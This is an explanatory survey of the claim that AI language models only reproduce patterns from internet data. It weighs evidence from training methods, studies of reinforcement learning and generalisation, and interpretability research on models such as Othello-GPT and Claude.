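# Do AI systems only reproduce patterns from internet data? The claim and the evidence on planning, new ideas and unseen tests

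## What does the claim say, and how does it hang together?

The claim that AI systems only reproduce patterns from internet data covers several related arguments about language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Proponents say these networks learn which words tend to follow which in internet text, and therefore cannot plan, have new ideas or solve problems unlike those in that text. Some writers hold that no machine of this kind could ever do these things, while others hold only that current ones do not. A related argument is that text leaves out most of what people learn by seeing, touching and moving things. Versions of the claim are much older than language models.

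### How developers make a language model

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly one unit affects another. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, without a programmer writing rules into the network.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the error is zero if that probability was 1 and grows as the probability falls. The text already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label it, and developers can use enormous amounts.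 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes training on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which will continue almost any text plausibly.

Developers then train the base model further. They may give it worked examples, such as questions with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, the output earns a reward or a penalty, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded kinds of output more likely. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Automatic checks matter to the dispute because the model learns from its own attempts and is scored on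 whether its answer is correct, regardless of how closely the answer resembles anything a person has written.

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, through reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the effect of this training with a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without the training answered "sugar cube" and gave a bad justification for each line. A reasoning model considered pencils, coffee beans and candles, rejected pencils and candles because being up high or drowned has little to do with how people make or use them, and settled on the coffee bean.

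### What models train on in 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training material. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest range on the form, and lists public web data, data from partnerships, human-generated text and synthetic data, which algorithms or simulations produce. Google (2026) reports that Gemini was pretrained on web documents, code, images, audio and video, then trained on instruction examples, reinforcement learning data and human preferences. Anthropic (2026) reports that its crawlers gathered text and images for Claude Opus 5, and its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists private datasets and synthetic data among the training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* reports that the model learned from audio, video,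 images and text together.

So "models learn from internet text" is out of date if it means text alone. But many of the images and videos also come from the internet, and synthetic data often comes from another language model that learned from human text, so it may carry the same patterns indirectly. Rewarded practice is the least like copying. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much each of these contributes because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, developers disclose little about their training data.

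### The argument in parts

Three premises carry the claim:

- Models learn from internet text.
- What they learn is the patterns of that text.
- The text under-represents physical experience.

Four conclusions follow from them, according to the people who make the argument. Each needs an extra assumption that they often leave unspoken.

| Conclusion | What it rests on | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|
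| Models do no real planning | They learn only patterns; the text lacks physical experience | Recalling likely text cannot do the work of searching through possible actions |
| Models have no new ideas | They learn only patterns | A recombination of old material is not a new idea |
| Models fail on unseen tests | They learn only patterns, and only those of internet text | The test differs from the training data in a way that matters |
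| Models have a collection of skills, not general intelligence | They fail on unseen tests | General intelligence means coping with unfamiliar tasks, and wide competence at familiar ones is not enough |

The claim depends mostly on what "patterns" means. Suppose a body of text contains thousands of correct sums. A network could store the sums as strings of characters, or it could learn the procedure of adding column by column and carrying. Both are patterns in the text. The claim's conclusions follow only if networks are confined to something like the stored strings, because a network that has learned the procedure can add numbers that nobody wrote down. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the field, defended this narrow reading in *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann. He contrasted the abstract meaning of "even number" with the list of all even numbers,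 and argued that neural networks work with the list.

One of the conclusions can also be true without the others. In a column for Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati denied that language models can plan but called them "amazing idea generators". A system can also plan without having general intelligence, as a chess program does when it searches many moves ahead but can do nothing outside chess. Lack of physical experience might explain why a model misjudges how a wet plate slips from a hand, but it cannot explain a failure on a puzzle whose rules and starting position fit into a paragraph.

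A false premise does not make the conclusions false either. A network that learned from a great deal of video might still be unable to plan. The updated list of training materials therefore weakens the argument but does not refute its conclusions, and each conclusion needs its own test.

### Where the claim comes from

The oldest version of the claim comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer. She said it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed testing machine intelligence through conversation, treated this as one of the main objections to thinking machines and replied to several forms of it. To the objection that a machine can "never do anything really new", he replied by asking who can be certain that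 his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. To the objection that a machine can never surprise anyone, he answered that machines often surprised him. He thought people see no merit in merely working out consequences because they wrongly assume that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once.

The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace* points out that surprise is a weak stand-in for originality, because a machine that only follows orders can still surprise a person. Turing's better reply was that a machine might learn. He proposed building something like a child's mind and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments that make a behaviour more or less likely to recur. Developers now do something close to this with reinforcement learning. Turing also anticipated the companion argument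 about the body. He wrote that the machine need not have legs or eyes, since the case of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, showed that education needs only some form of two-way communication. However, Keller had touch and movement, so her case doesn't show what a learner with only text could achieve.

Lovelace's objection applied to machines that follow instructions. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, raised a different one about machines that learn from examples. He trained small networks to copy a ten-digit binary number from input to output. A network trained on all 1,024 possible numbers mastered the task. Another was trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. Given 1111111111, it returned 1111111110. Changing the number of units or layers, or the learning rate, made no difference. People who see a few examples with even numbers say at once that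 the output equals the input.

The training rule caused this because it adjusted the weights leading to each output unit independently. Nine units learned to copy, but their learning did not affect the tenth, which had been trained only on zeros. Marcus conceded that the network's answer was a reasonable inference from its examples, but argued that people make a different one.

From this he defined a "training space". Each input is treated as a list of features, and it lies inside the space if every one of its feature values occurred somewhere in training, even if that combination never did. If any value is new, the input lies outside. Generalising inside the space is informally called interpolation, and generalising outside it is called extrapolation, which his networks could not do. The current terms, "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution", are looser. They mean similar to or different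 from the examples the model trained on, and they mean little unless someone specifies in what respect.

Under the 1998 definition, whether an input is new depends on how the network encodes it. In another of Marcus's tests, a network learned sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and then had to complete "a blicket is a ...". It failed. Each word had its own unit, so "blicket" was a feature value that had never occurred in training. A present-day language model would usually receive the same invented word as a few familiar tokens, so by Marcus's definition the sentence could fall inside the training space. Nearly every text falls inside it, because the tokens can spell almost anything. A contributor to the online discussion *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* argued that if "inside the training distribution" covers everything ever written and every abstract recombination of it, it is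 unclear what remains outside, and a critic can always declare after a failure that the question must have been outside. The claim is therefore testable only if someone fixes the boundary before the test.

Twenty years later Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, extended the criticism to the neural networks popular at the time. A program that played the video game Breakout appeared to have discovered how to tunnel through a wall of bricks, but a more advanced successor failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height. Sixteen systems that answered questions about short passages averaged 75% correct, but only 36% after researchers added one distracting sentence to each passage. These are good examples of skill without understanding, though all the systems were specialists with far narrower training than a current language model.

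The claim became famous through the phrase "stochastic parrot", which came from linguistics and ethics. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) uses it for a system that stitches together sequences of words by their probabilities "without any reference to meaning". The paper argues that language pairs form with meaning and that a language model's training data contains only the form. On this view, the model's text has no intention to communicate behind it, and no model of the world or of the reader. Readers supply the meaning themselves, because people cannot help interpreting fluent language as if somebody meant it. The paper focused mainly on bias, environmental impact and the harm that follows when people trust such text, and it made no predictions about planning or mathematics. But its denial that a language model contains any model of the world does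 bear on planning, since a planner needs some way to work out what its actions would lead to. Researchers can look inside a network for a world model, so this part of the claim is empirical.

### What "cannot" means, and of what

Marcus has made the claim at different strengths. In 1998 he offered a proof that covered only particular kinds of network with a particular training rule. The proof does not carry over without further argument to transformers, the design behind today's language models, because they apply the same weights at every position in a text, so what they learn at one position is available at the others. In the headings of his 2018 paper, he described what deep learning "thus far" could not do. More recently, he wrote in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* that the generalisations of neural networks "tend to break down" outside the training distribution. *This one important fact about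 current AI explains almost everything* states flatly that the techniques of generative AI "will fail" far enough from the trained examples.

Evidence affects these versions differently. One clear success refutes "never" for the kind of system that achieved it. Failures, even repeated ones, support only "not yet", unless an argument based on how the system works explains why they must continue. Lists of current limits also go out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, recorded wide agreement among experts that AI could not complete multi-day projects alone, do useful household work through robots, or solve mathematical and scientific problems that require novel insight. The report presented these as limits of the systems that existed at the time.

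The claim also depends on whether "cannot" describes a base model, a model trained further with reinforcement learning, or a whole system. A base model, which has only been through pretraining, is closest to the picture of a machine that continues internet text. Reinforcement learning then changes the model's weights. Developers also surround the model with software, called a harness, that gives it memory, web access, the ability to run programs and the chance to try again. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system built around several models. A system can therefore plan with the help of a separate search program even when the model inside it cannot plan. Marcus has long recommended combining neural networks with older, rule-based AI, so the success of such a hybrid would count in his favour. It would count against only those who deny that any system containing a language model can do the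 task.

### Who defends the claim and who disputes it

Several researchers defend parts of the claim today. Marcus holds that networks fail on inputs very different from their training examples, and Emily Bender holds that models handle the form of language without its meaning. Kambhampati says models do "approximate retrieval", meaning that they rebuild likely text from memory without reasoning from principles. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that text carries too little information about the physical world. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that imitating people can't replace learning from experience. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, distinguishes skill from the ability to learn new tasks efficiently.

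On the other side, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, says that a model has to understand a text to predict its next word well. Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues go further and argue that current language models have general intelligence.

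## Must a system trained to predict text only repeat what it has read?

A system trained to predict text can do more than repeat what it has read, unless "repeat" covers everything it can do with what it has learned. People use "reproducing patterns" to mean at least four different things, which differ in how far the output can go beyond the training text.

### Four meanings of "reproducing patterns"

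A model copies a passage when it receives the first line of the Gettysburg Address and continues with the rest. It fills a template when it writes "Dear Ms Okafor, thank you for your order of two lamps" after reading thousands of such letters with other names and goods. It blends known examples when it writes a limerick about value-added tax, taking the form from limericks and the content from tax guides. It applies a learned procedure when it adds 70,482,913 and 5,618,207 column by column and gets 76,101,120, a sum that probably nobody had written down before.

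All of these use patterns in the training text, but only a model that could do nothing but copy, or perhaps fill in templates, would necessarily fail on sums it hadn't seen.

The boundaries are not sharp. Writing a limerick on any topic someone names, for example, is already something like a procedure. The output alone rarely shows how a model produced it, because a model that had read a sum somewhere could have copied the answer. Researchers therefore look inside networks and write new test questions, which later sections cover. The question here is whether training on text limits a model to copying.

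### What low loss does and does not settle

One popular argument says yes. Pretraining rewards a model for matching text that already exists, so the better the model gets, the closer it must come to an echo of that text. For a text made of tokens w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, the error that pretraining reduces, called the loss, is

L = − Σ log P(wᵢ₊₁ | w₁, …, wᵢ)

Here P is the model's probability for the actual next token, and the sum runs over every position in the text.

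The training loss is calculated only from positions in the training text. A prompt that nobody has written adds nothing to it, so two models can have the same loss and behave differently on that prompt. For example, Marcus's network was trained on even numbers written in binary. The rules "copy all ten digits" and "copy nine digits and end with 0" both have zero loss on those numbers, but they give different answers for 1111111111. Low loss therefore neither rules out novelty nor guarantees it. This also affects Hinton's argument that good prediction takes understanding, so both sides need a further reason to think that training leads to one kind of solution and not another.

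A model that predicted text perfectly would do more than repeat what it had read. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) split the expected loss into two parts. The first is the entropy of language, which no model can remove because people continue the same sentence in different ways. The second is excess entropy, the gap between the model's probabilities and how often people would choose each word. A model with no excess entropy would continue a text with the same variety as people do.

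They illustrate excess entropy with a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A reader knows at once that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability has an excess entropy of log 2 on that question. To remove the excess, it has to learn something about councilmen and demonstrations that the sentence doesn't state.

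Developers also measure loss on held-out text, which the model has not read. In large training runs, this loss is almost equal to the loss on the training text, because the model goes through most passages only once or a few times. A system that only stored passages would do badly on held-out text, so this is good evidence against pure copying. It is weaker evidence about how the model handles unfamiliar kinds of text, because the held-out text comes from the same sources as the training text.

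### Why "they only interpolate" is a poor description

Another version of the argument, a geometric one, holds that neural networks interpolate between their training examples and cannot extrapolate beyond them. To make this exact, researchers treat each example as a point whose coordinates are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Under this definition, a network interpolates when a new example falls inside the convex hull of its training examples and extrapolates when it falls outside.

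By this definition, networks almost never interpolate. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about points picked at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier points tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. That threshold is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and about 6 × 10²⁷ for 200. The paper's images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, have 150,528 dimensions.

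This is because a point lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every earlier point in just one direction, and a high-dimensional space has a huge number of directions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that volume also concentrates near the edge. In 100 dimensions, more than 99% of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 5% of its radius.

The same is true of real images, even after a network has reduced each one to a shorter list of numbers. When Balestriero and colleagues kept ten numbers per image from such a list, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20, the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Networks still classify images outside the hull well, so being outside it does not predict failure.

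This refutes "they only interpolate" if interpolation means staying inside the hull. But the refutation shows little, because a new photograph of a cat can lie outside the hull and still look much like the cats in the training set. *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes the extrapolation in image classification as "significant yet limited". *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the hull test useless once there are more dimensions than data points, since almost every new point then falls outside the hull.

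Marcus defined interpolation differently. His ten-digit binary numbers are the corners of a ten-dimensional cube, and no corner of a cube lies in the convex hull of the others. Under the hull definition, handling any number left out of training is therefore extrapolation, whether the number is even or odd. Marcus's definition puts the even numbers inside the training space and the odd numbers outside it, which matches where his network failed.

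### Counting the combinations

A more useful way to judge whether a text input is new is by the combination of skills it calls for. Suppose there are 1,000 basic skills, such as using a metaphor or working out what a pronoun refers to. They form about 8.25 trillion different sets of five. Suppose a model trains on 30 trillion tokens, or 300 billion passages of 100 tokens each. If each passage shows exactly five skills, the training text can cover at most 3.6% of the sets. A model that could handle most of the sets would have to handle combinations it had never read.

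The assumption of five skills a passage matters a great deal, because a passage with more skills contains many sets of five at once.

| Skills shown in each passage | Sets of five in each passage | Most of the 8.25 trillion sets the text could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3.6% |
| 6 | 6 | 22% |
| 7 | 21 | 76% |
| 8 | 56 | all of them |

If each passage uses eight skills, the argument fails for sets of five skills but holds for larger sets. There are about 1.4 quadrillion sets of six, and the passages could cover at most 0.6% of them. Arora and Goyal use a more extreme case, with 10,000 skills taken eight at a time. That gives more than 10²⁷ sets, far more than any collection of text could contain.

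Counting shows that most combinations of skills are missing from the training text, but it doesn't show that a model can handle them. Arora and Goyal try to prove that it can, assuming that each passage requires a random handful of skills and that multiple-choice questions about the passage can test whether the model understood it. They also use a scaling law from earlier experiments, under which making both the model and its training text ten times larger roughly halves the excess entropy.

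Because skills mix at random across passages, misunderstanding a small share of passages cannot seriously weaken most skills. The proof then joins passages in pairs. A model fails a pair if it fails either passage, so it fails pairs about twice as often as single passages. A larger model that makes half as many errors therefore does as well on pairs of skills as the smaller model did on single skills. Each tenfold enlargement doubles the number of skills the model can combine, so three enlargements take it from one skill to eight.

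The proof covers understanding a passage, not writing one. It also covers only passages from the same distribution as the training text, so it applies to new combinations in familiar kinds of text but not to unfamiliar kinds.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on writing. The researchers listed 101 language skills and 100 fairly rare topics, picked a few skills and one topic at random, and asked a model to write a short text on the topic that showed all the skills. One task asked for three sentences about dueling that contained self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote about a boastful duelist who would blame any defeat on uneven ground. Its text had four sentences, one more than allowed, and it shortened the text when asked to check it. The researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average to complete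 tasks with four skills.

In the strictest version of the test, which left out common skills and penalised naming a skill, GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of tasks with five skills and 8% of those with six. Yu and colleagues estimated how many of these combinations could have appeared in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. They multiplied upper limits on how often each skill and topic occurs by the number of sentences in the collection. By this estimate, RedPajama could hold examples of at most 7% of the five-skill combinations, so at least 5 of GPT-4's 12 percentage points came from combinations it had not seen. With six skills the limit was 0.1%, so nearly all of the 8% was new. They found no such evidence for any other model they tested.

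The estimate assumes that skills occur independently of each other. The researchers checked this only for pairs, and skills that tend to occur together, such as the fallacies listed in a logic textbook, would make precedents more common than estimated. GPT-4 also graded its own work, though people spot-checked the grades. Given these weaknesses, the margin for five skills is too small to be strong evidence, but the margin for six is wide enough to allow for a large error. The result also doesn't directly address the argument by Bender and her colleagues, who used "stochastic parrot" to describe a system without meaning, whether or not its combinations were new.

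Reasoning involves more than the blending a critic might see in all this, because the order of the steps matters too. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) found that small transformers can put learned steps together in new orders. They trained networks on paths through artificial graphs, where the allowed next token depended only on the last few. The number of examples needed grew with the number of separate steps, not with the far larger number of complete paths. In some cases, networks learned more than 95% of the paths after training on about one in 100 billion of them. The networks also gave a reasonable probability to paths much longer than any in training.

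One result from the same experiments partly supports the critics. When the researchers relabelled the tokens differently in each stretch to disguise the paths, the networks needed many more examples. They had learned the steps as written, not the simpler structure underneath.

### How a model can outplay its teachers

A model that learns only from people can sometimes outperform them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed this with chess. They trained transformers to predict the next character in records of games from the website Lichess, without showing them a board or telling them the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The first two reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not surpass the players it learned from.

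The weaker groups' models surpassed their players only at low temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses its moves. A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation. At a temperature of 1 it draws moves in proportion to those probabilities, while near 0 it almost always takes the most probable one.

Zhang and colleagues analysed an idealised case with unlimited data in which each player contributes equally. They proved that a perfect imitator cannot beat the best player's average result if it draws moves in proportion to how often the players make them. Such an imitator plays like a randomly chosen player from the group, so its average result is the average of theirs. To this extent, the argument that imitation cannot exceed its source is sound.

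Suppose that in some position each player finds the good move 60% of the time and otherwise makes one of several different mistakes. A model that has learned these frequencies will play the good move 60% of the time if it draws moves in proportion to their probability, and every time if it takes the most probable move. Low temperature works as a majority vote, which the good move wins because the mistakes are spread over several moves. In the model trained on players rated up to 1000, most of the gain came from a small number of positions, which is consistent with weak players playing reasonably until they blunder.

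Voting also works when people know different subjects. If each of several experts is reliable in one area and guesses at random elsewhere, the reliable expert's answer tends to win the vote in each area. A model can then do better overall than any person it learned from, even though each of its answers came from one of them.

A vote cannot help when most people make the same mistake, because that mistake is then the most probable answer. It also cannot find a move that nobody plays. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 group left no room for improvement because its games were less varied. A player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 with errors added, but the same relationship does not hold between players rated 1500 and 2000. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that models can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

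### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning might go further than text prediction, because it rewards a correct result even if no person has reached it that way. Go programs trained with reinforcement learning discovered new strategies and surpassed human players. Researchers disagree about whether language models gain anything comparable from it in mathematics and programming.

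Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% chance per attempt therefore has a 92% chance of succeeding within 256 attempts. So pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves the problems, while pass@256 roughly indicates how many it can solve at all.

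With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained models solved more problems than their base models, but the base models solved more once k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, the base version of a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than the trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 (the share of problems solved in one attempt) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems during training, while pass@256 fell. The training had made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but the model had stopped producing some rare ones.

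Lucky guesses do not explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest arithmetic problems the base model solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, did widen the range of problems the model could solve.

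Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning does not produce fundamentally new reasoning. The evidence for this is good on short problems, where the base model succeeds within a practical number of attempts, but it applies less well to long tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of finishing is about 1 in 10³⁰, so no practical number of attempts would produce a success. If training raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the chance of finishing becomes 37%, so training has made the whole task feasible even though the base model could already do each step.

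Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the ordinary method tends to stay within that range. It makes several attempts at a problem and scores each one against the group's average:

score = (reward − average reward) / spread of the rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, those two get positive scores, the others get negative ones, and the model shifts towards what worked. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every score is zero, so the model learns nothing from problems that are too hard for it.

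To remedy this, they found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained it briefly on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then returned to reinforcement learning. They ran three rounds of this on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points relative to the base models, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' results. With the teacher's help, it rose by 9.8 points.

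The teacher supplied the missing ideas, so the experiment does not show a model discovering them by itself. It does show that a little outside help can widen a base model's range. Cai and colleagues also cite research in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning widened the range. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would do so, and named better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment as likely ways to widen it.

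## Do the models' inner workings show stored patterns or general procedures?

Researchers who look inside language models find both stored patterns and general procedures, and a model sometimes uses both on the same question. The clearest examples of general procedures come from small networks trained on a single task. Studies of commercial models in 2025 and 2026 also found intermediate steps that the models did not write out, and words chosen well before the models wrote them. The best example of stored patterns is arithmetic, which several models do with a large collection of narrow rules.

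### How researchers look inside a network

While a network processes a text, each of its units takes a numerical value, called an activation. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer reads the list and adds to it. Researchers can see all of these numbers, but it is hard to find out what they represent.

One method is probing, in which researchers train a small second program, the probe, to predict something from the activations, such as whether a square on a game board is occupied. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. A powerful probe may also have worked out the answer itself from cruder information, so researchers check for this by running the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

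In an intervention, researchers change some activations partway through the calculation to test whether the network uses the information. If the output changes as predicted, those activations helped to produce the original output. Other factors may also have contributed, though, and the model may work differently on other questions. A large enough change can also put the network into a state that no real text would produce.

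Researchers can also trace an output back to training documents. The direct way would be to delete one document, train the model again and compare the results, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result instead:

influence = − (∇ log P(answer))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ L(document)

The two ∇ terms describe how small changes to the weights would alter the answer's log probability and the document's loss. H describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights change. The influence is positive if counting the document more heavily in training would have made the answer more probable. The estimate relies on several approximations, and it shows which documents mattered but not how the model calculates.

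### Addition on a dial

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the whole procedure that a one-layer transformer had learned for addition modulo 113. Here, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 50 comes after 49. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

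The procedure resembles adding on a dial with 113 marks, each about 3.19 degrees apart. The number 100 sits at 318.6 degrees and 50 at 159.3 degrees. Together they make 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, and that is the position of 37. The network stores the sine and cosine of each number's angle and adds the angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

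It then scores every candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the sum. The right answer, 37, scores 1, but on this dial its neighbours 36 and 38 would score 0.998, which is too close to tell apart reliably. The network therefore uses five dials, on which adding 1 moves the pointer by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks. On the 14-mark dial, 45 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 marks fall one mark short of a full turn. On the 35-mark dial, it scores −0.99. If all five dials count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 scores about 1.4.

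Experiments that altered the network supported this account. When the researchers removed the five frequencies that correspond to these dials, the network did no better than chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, it did slightly better than before.

The network had started by memorising. It soon got every training pair right but failed on most others, and its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the dials had formed gradually before the jump, alongside the memorised answers. The jump came when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed those answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised answers as noise that hampered the general procedure until then.

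Other small networks may not learn the same procedure. Earlier work, recounted in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), found that changing the training settings could produce a different mechanism for the same task. A mechanism can also look more complicated than it is. A network trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency at once, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed it with mathematics suited to multiplication and found that it turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so they can be multiplied by adding the exponents. The result, 3⁶, equals 1 modulo 7, as does 2 × 4 = 8.

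These networks show that training on examples can produce a general procedure. But they trained on a tiny set of examples thousands of times, while a language model trains on most of its text once or a few times.

### A board that the network never saw

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, studied a task closer to language. In the board game Othello, players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games, written only as lists of the squares played. It learned to predict the next move without being shown the board or the rules, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers trained another copy without the quarter of possible games that open on the square C5. Its predictions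 were illegal 0.02% of the time, a result that recalling whole games cannot explain.

Probes recovered the board from the network's activations. At the best layer, they were wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for the same layer of an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The two lists differed by an average of 0.12 moves per position, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions.

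The method worked equally well, with a difference of 0.06 moves, on boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. No list of games could have contained those positions, so the network must have used something like the board itself.

Simple probes, which only add up weighted activations, failed to find the board, partly because researchers used them to look for black and white discs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the same network represents discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, which simple probes can read easily. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models trained on Othello moves, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal representations to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

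This is good evidence that a system trained only on sequences can form a model of what lies behind them. But Othello is a very small world, with exact rules and a complete record of every move.

### Unspoken steps in commercial models

Large language models are much harder to analyse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of it from 30 million "features", components that each tend to respond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features led to an answer, then tested the explanation by intervening in the original model. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes.

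In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had used an intermediate step, Texas, that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. It also had a shortcut that led directly from Dallas to Austin.

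In another example, the model received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

These features also shaped the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. In one poem, the first line was about moonlight and the model had originally ended the next line with "night". With "green" inserted, it wrote about a meadow instead.

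So training on the next token does not restrict a model to planning only one token ahead. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some. Choosing the last word of a line in advance is also a much simpler kind of planning than the behavioural tests require.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports similar steps in newer models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers measured how a small change in the activations at each layer affects the chance that the model will produce a given word, next or later in the text. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a direction in the activations for each word. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at any moment. The researchers call the patterns these directions form the J-space.

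Researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the J-space, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, these swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Changing the intermediate step took effect at earlier layers than changing the answer, which suggests that the swap did not simply insert the new answer.

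In longer calculations, the results of each step also appeared in the right order. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21 rose to the top of the J-space first, then 42, and finally 49.

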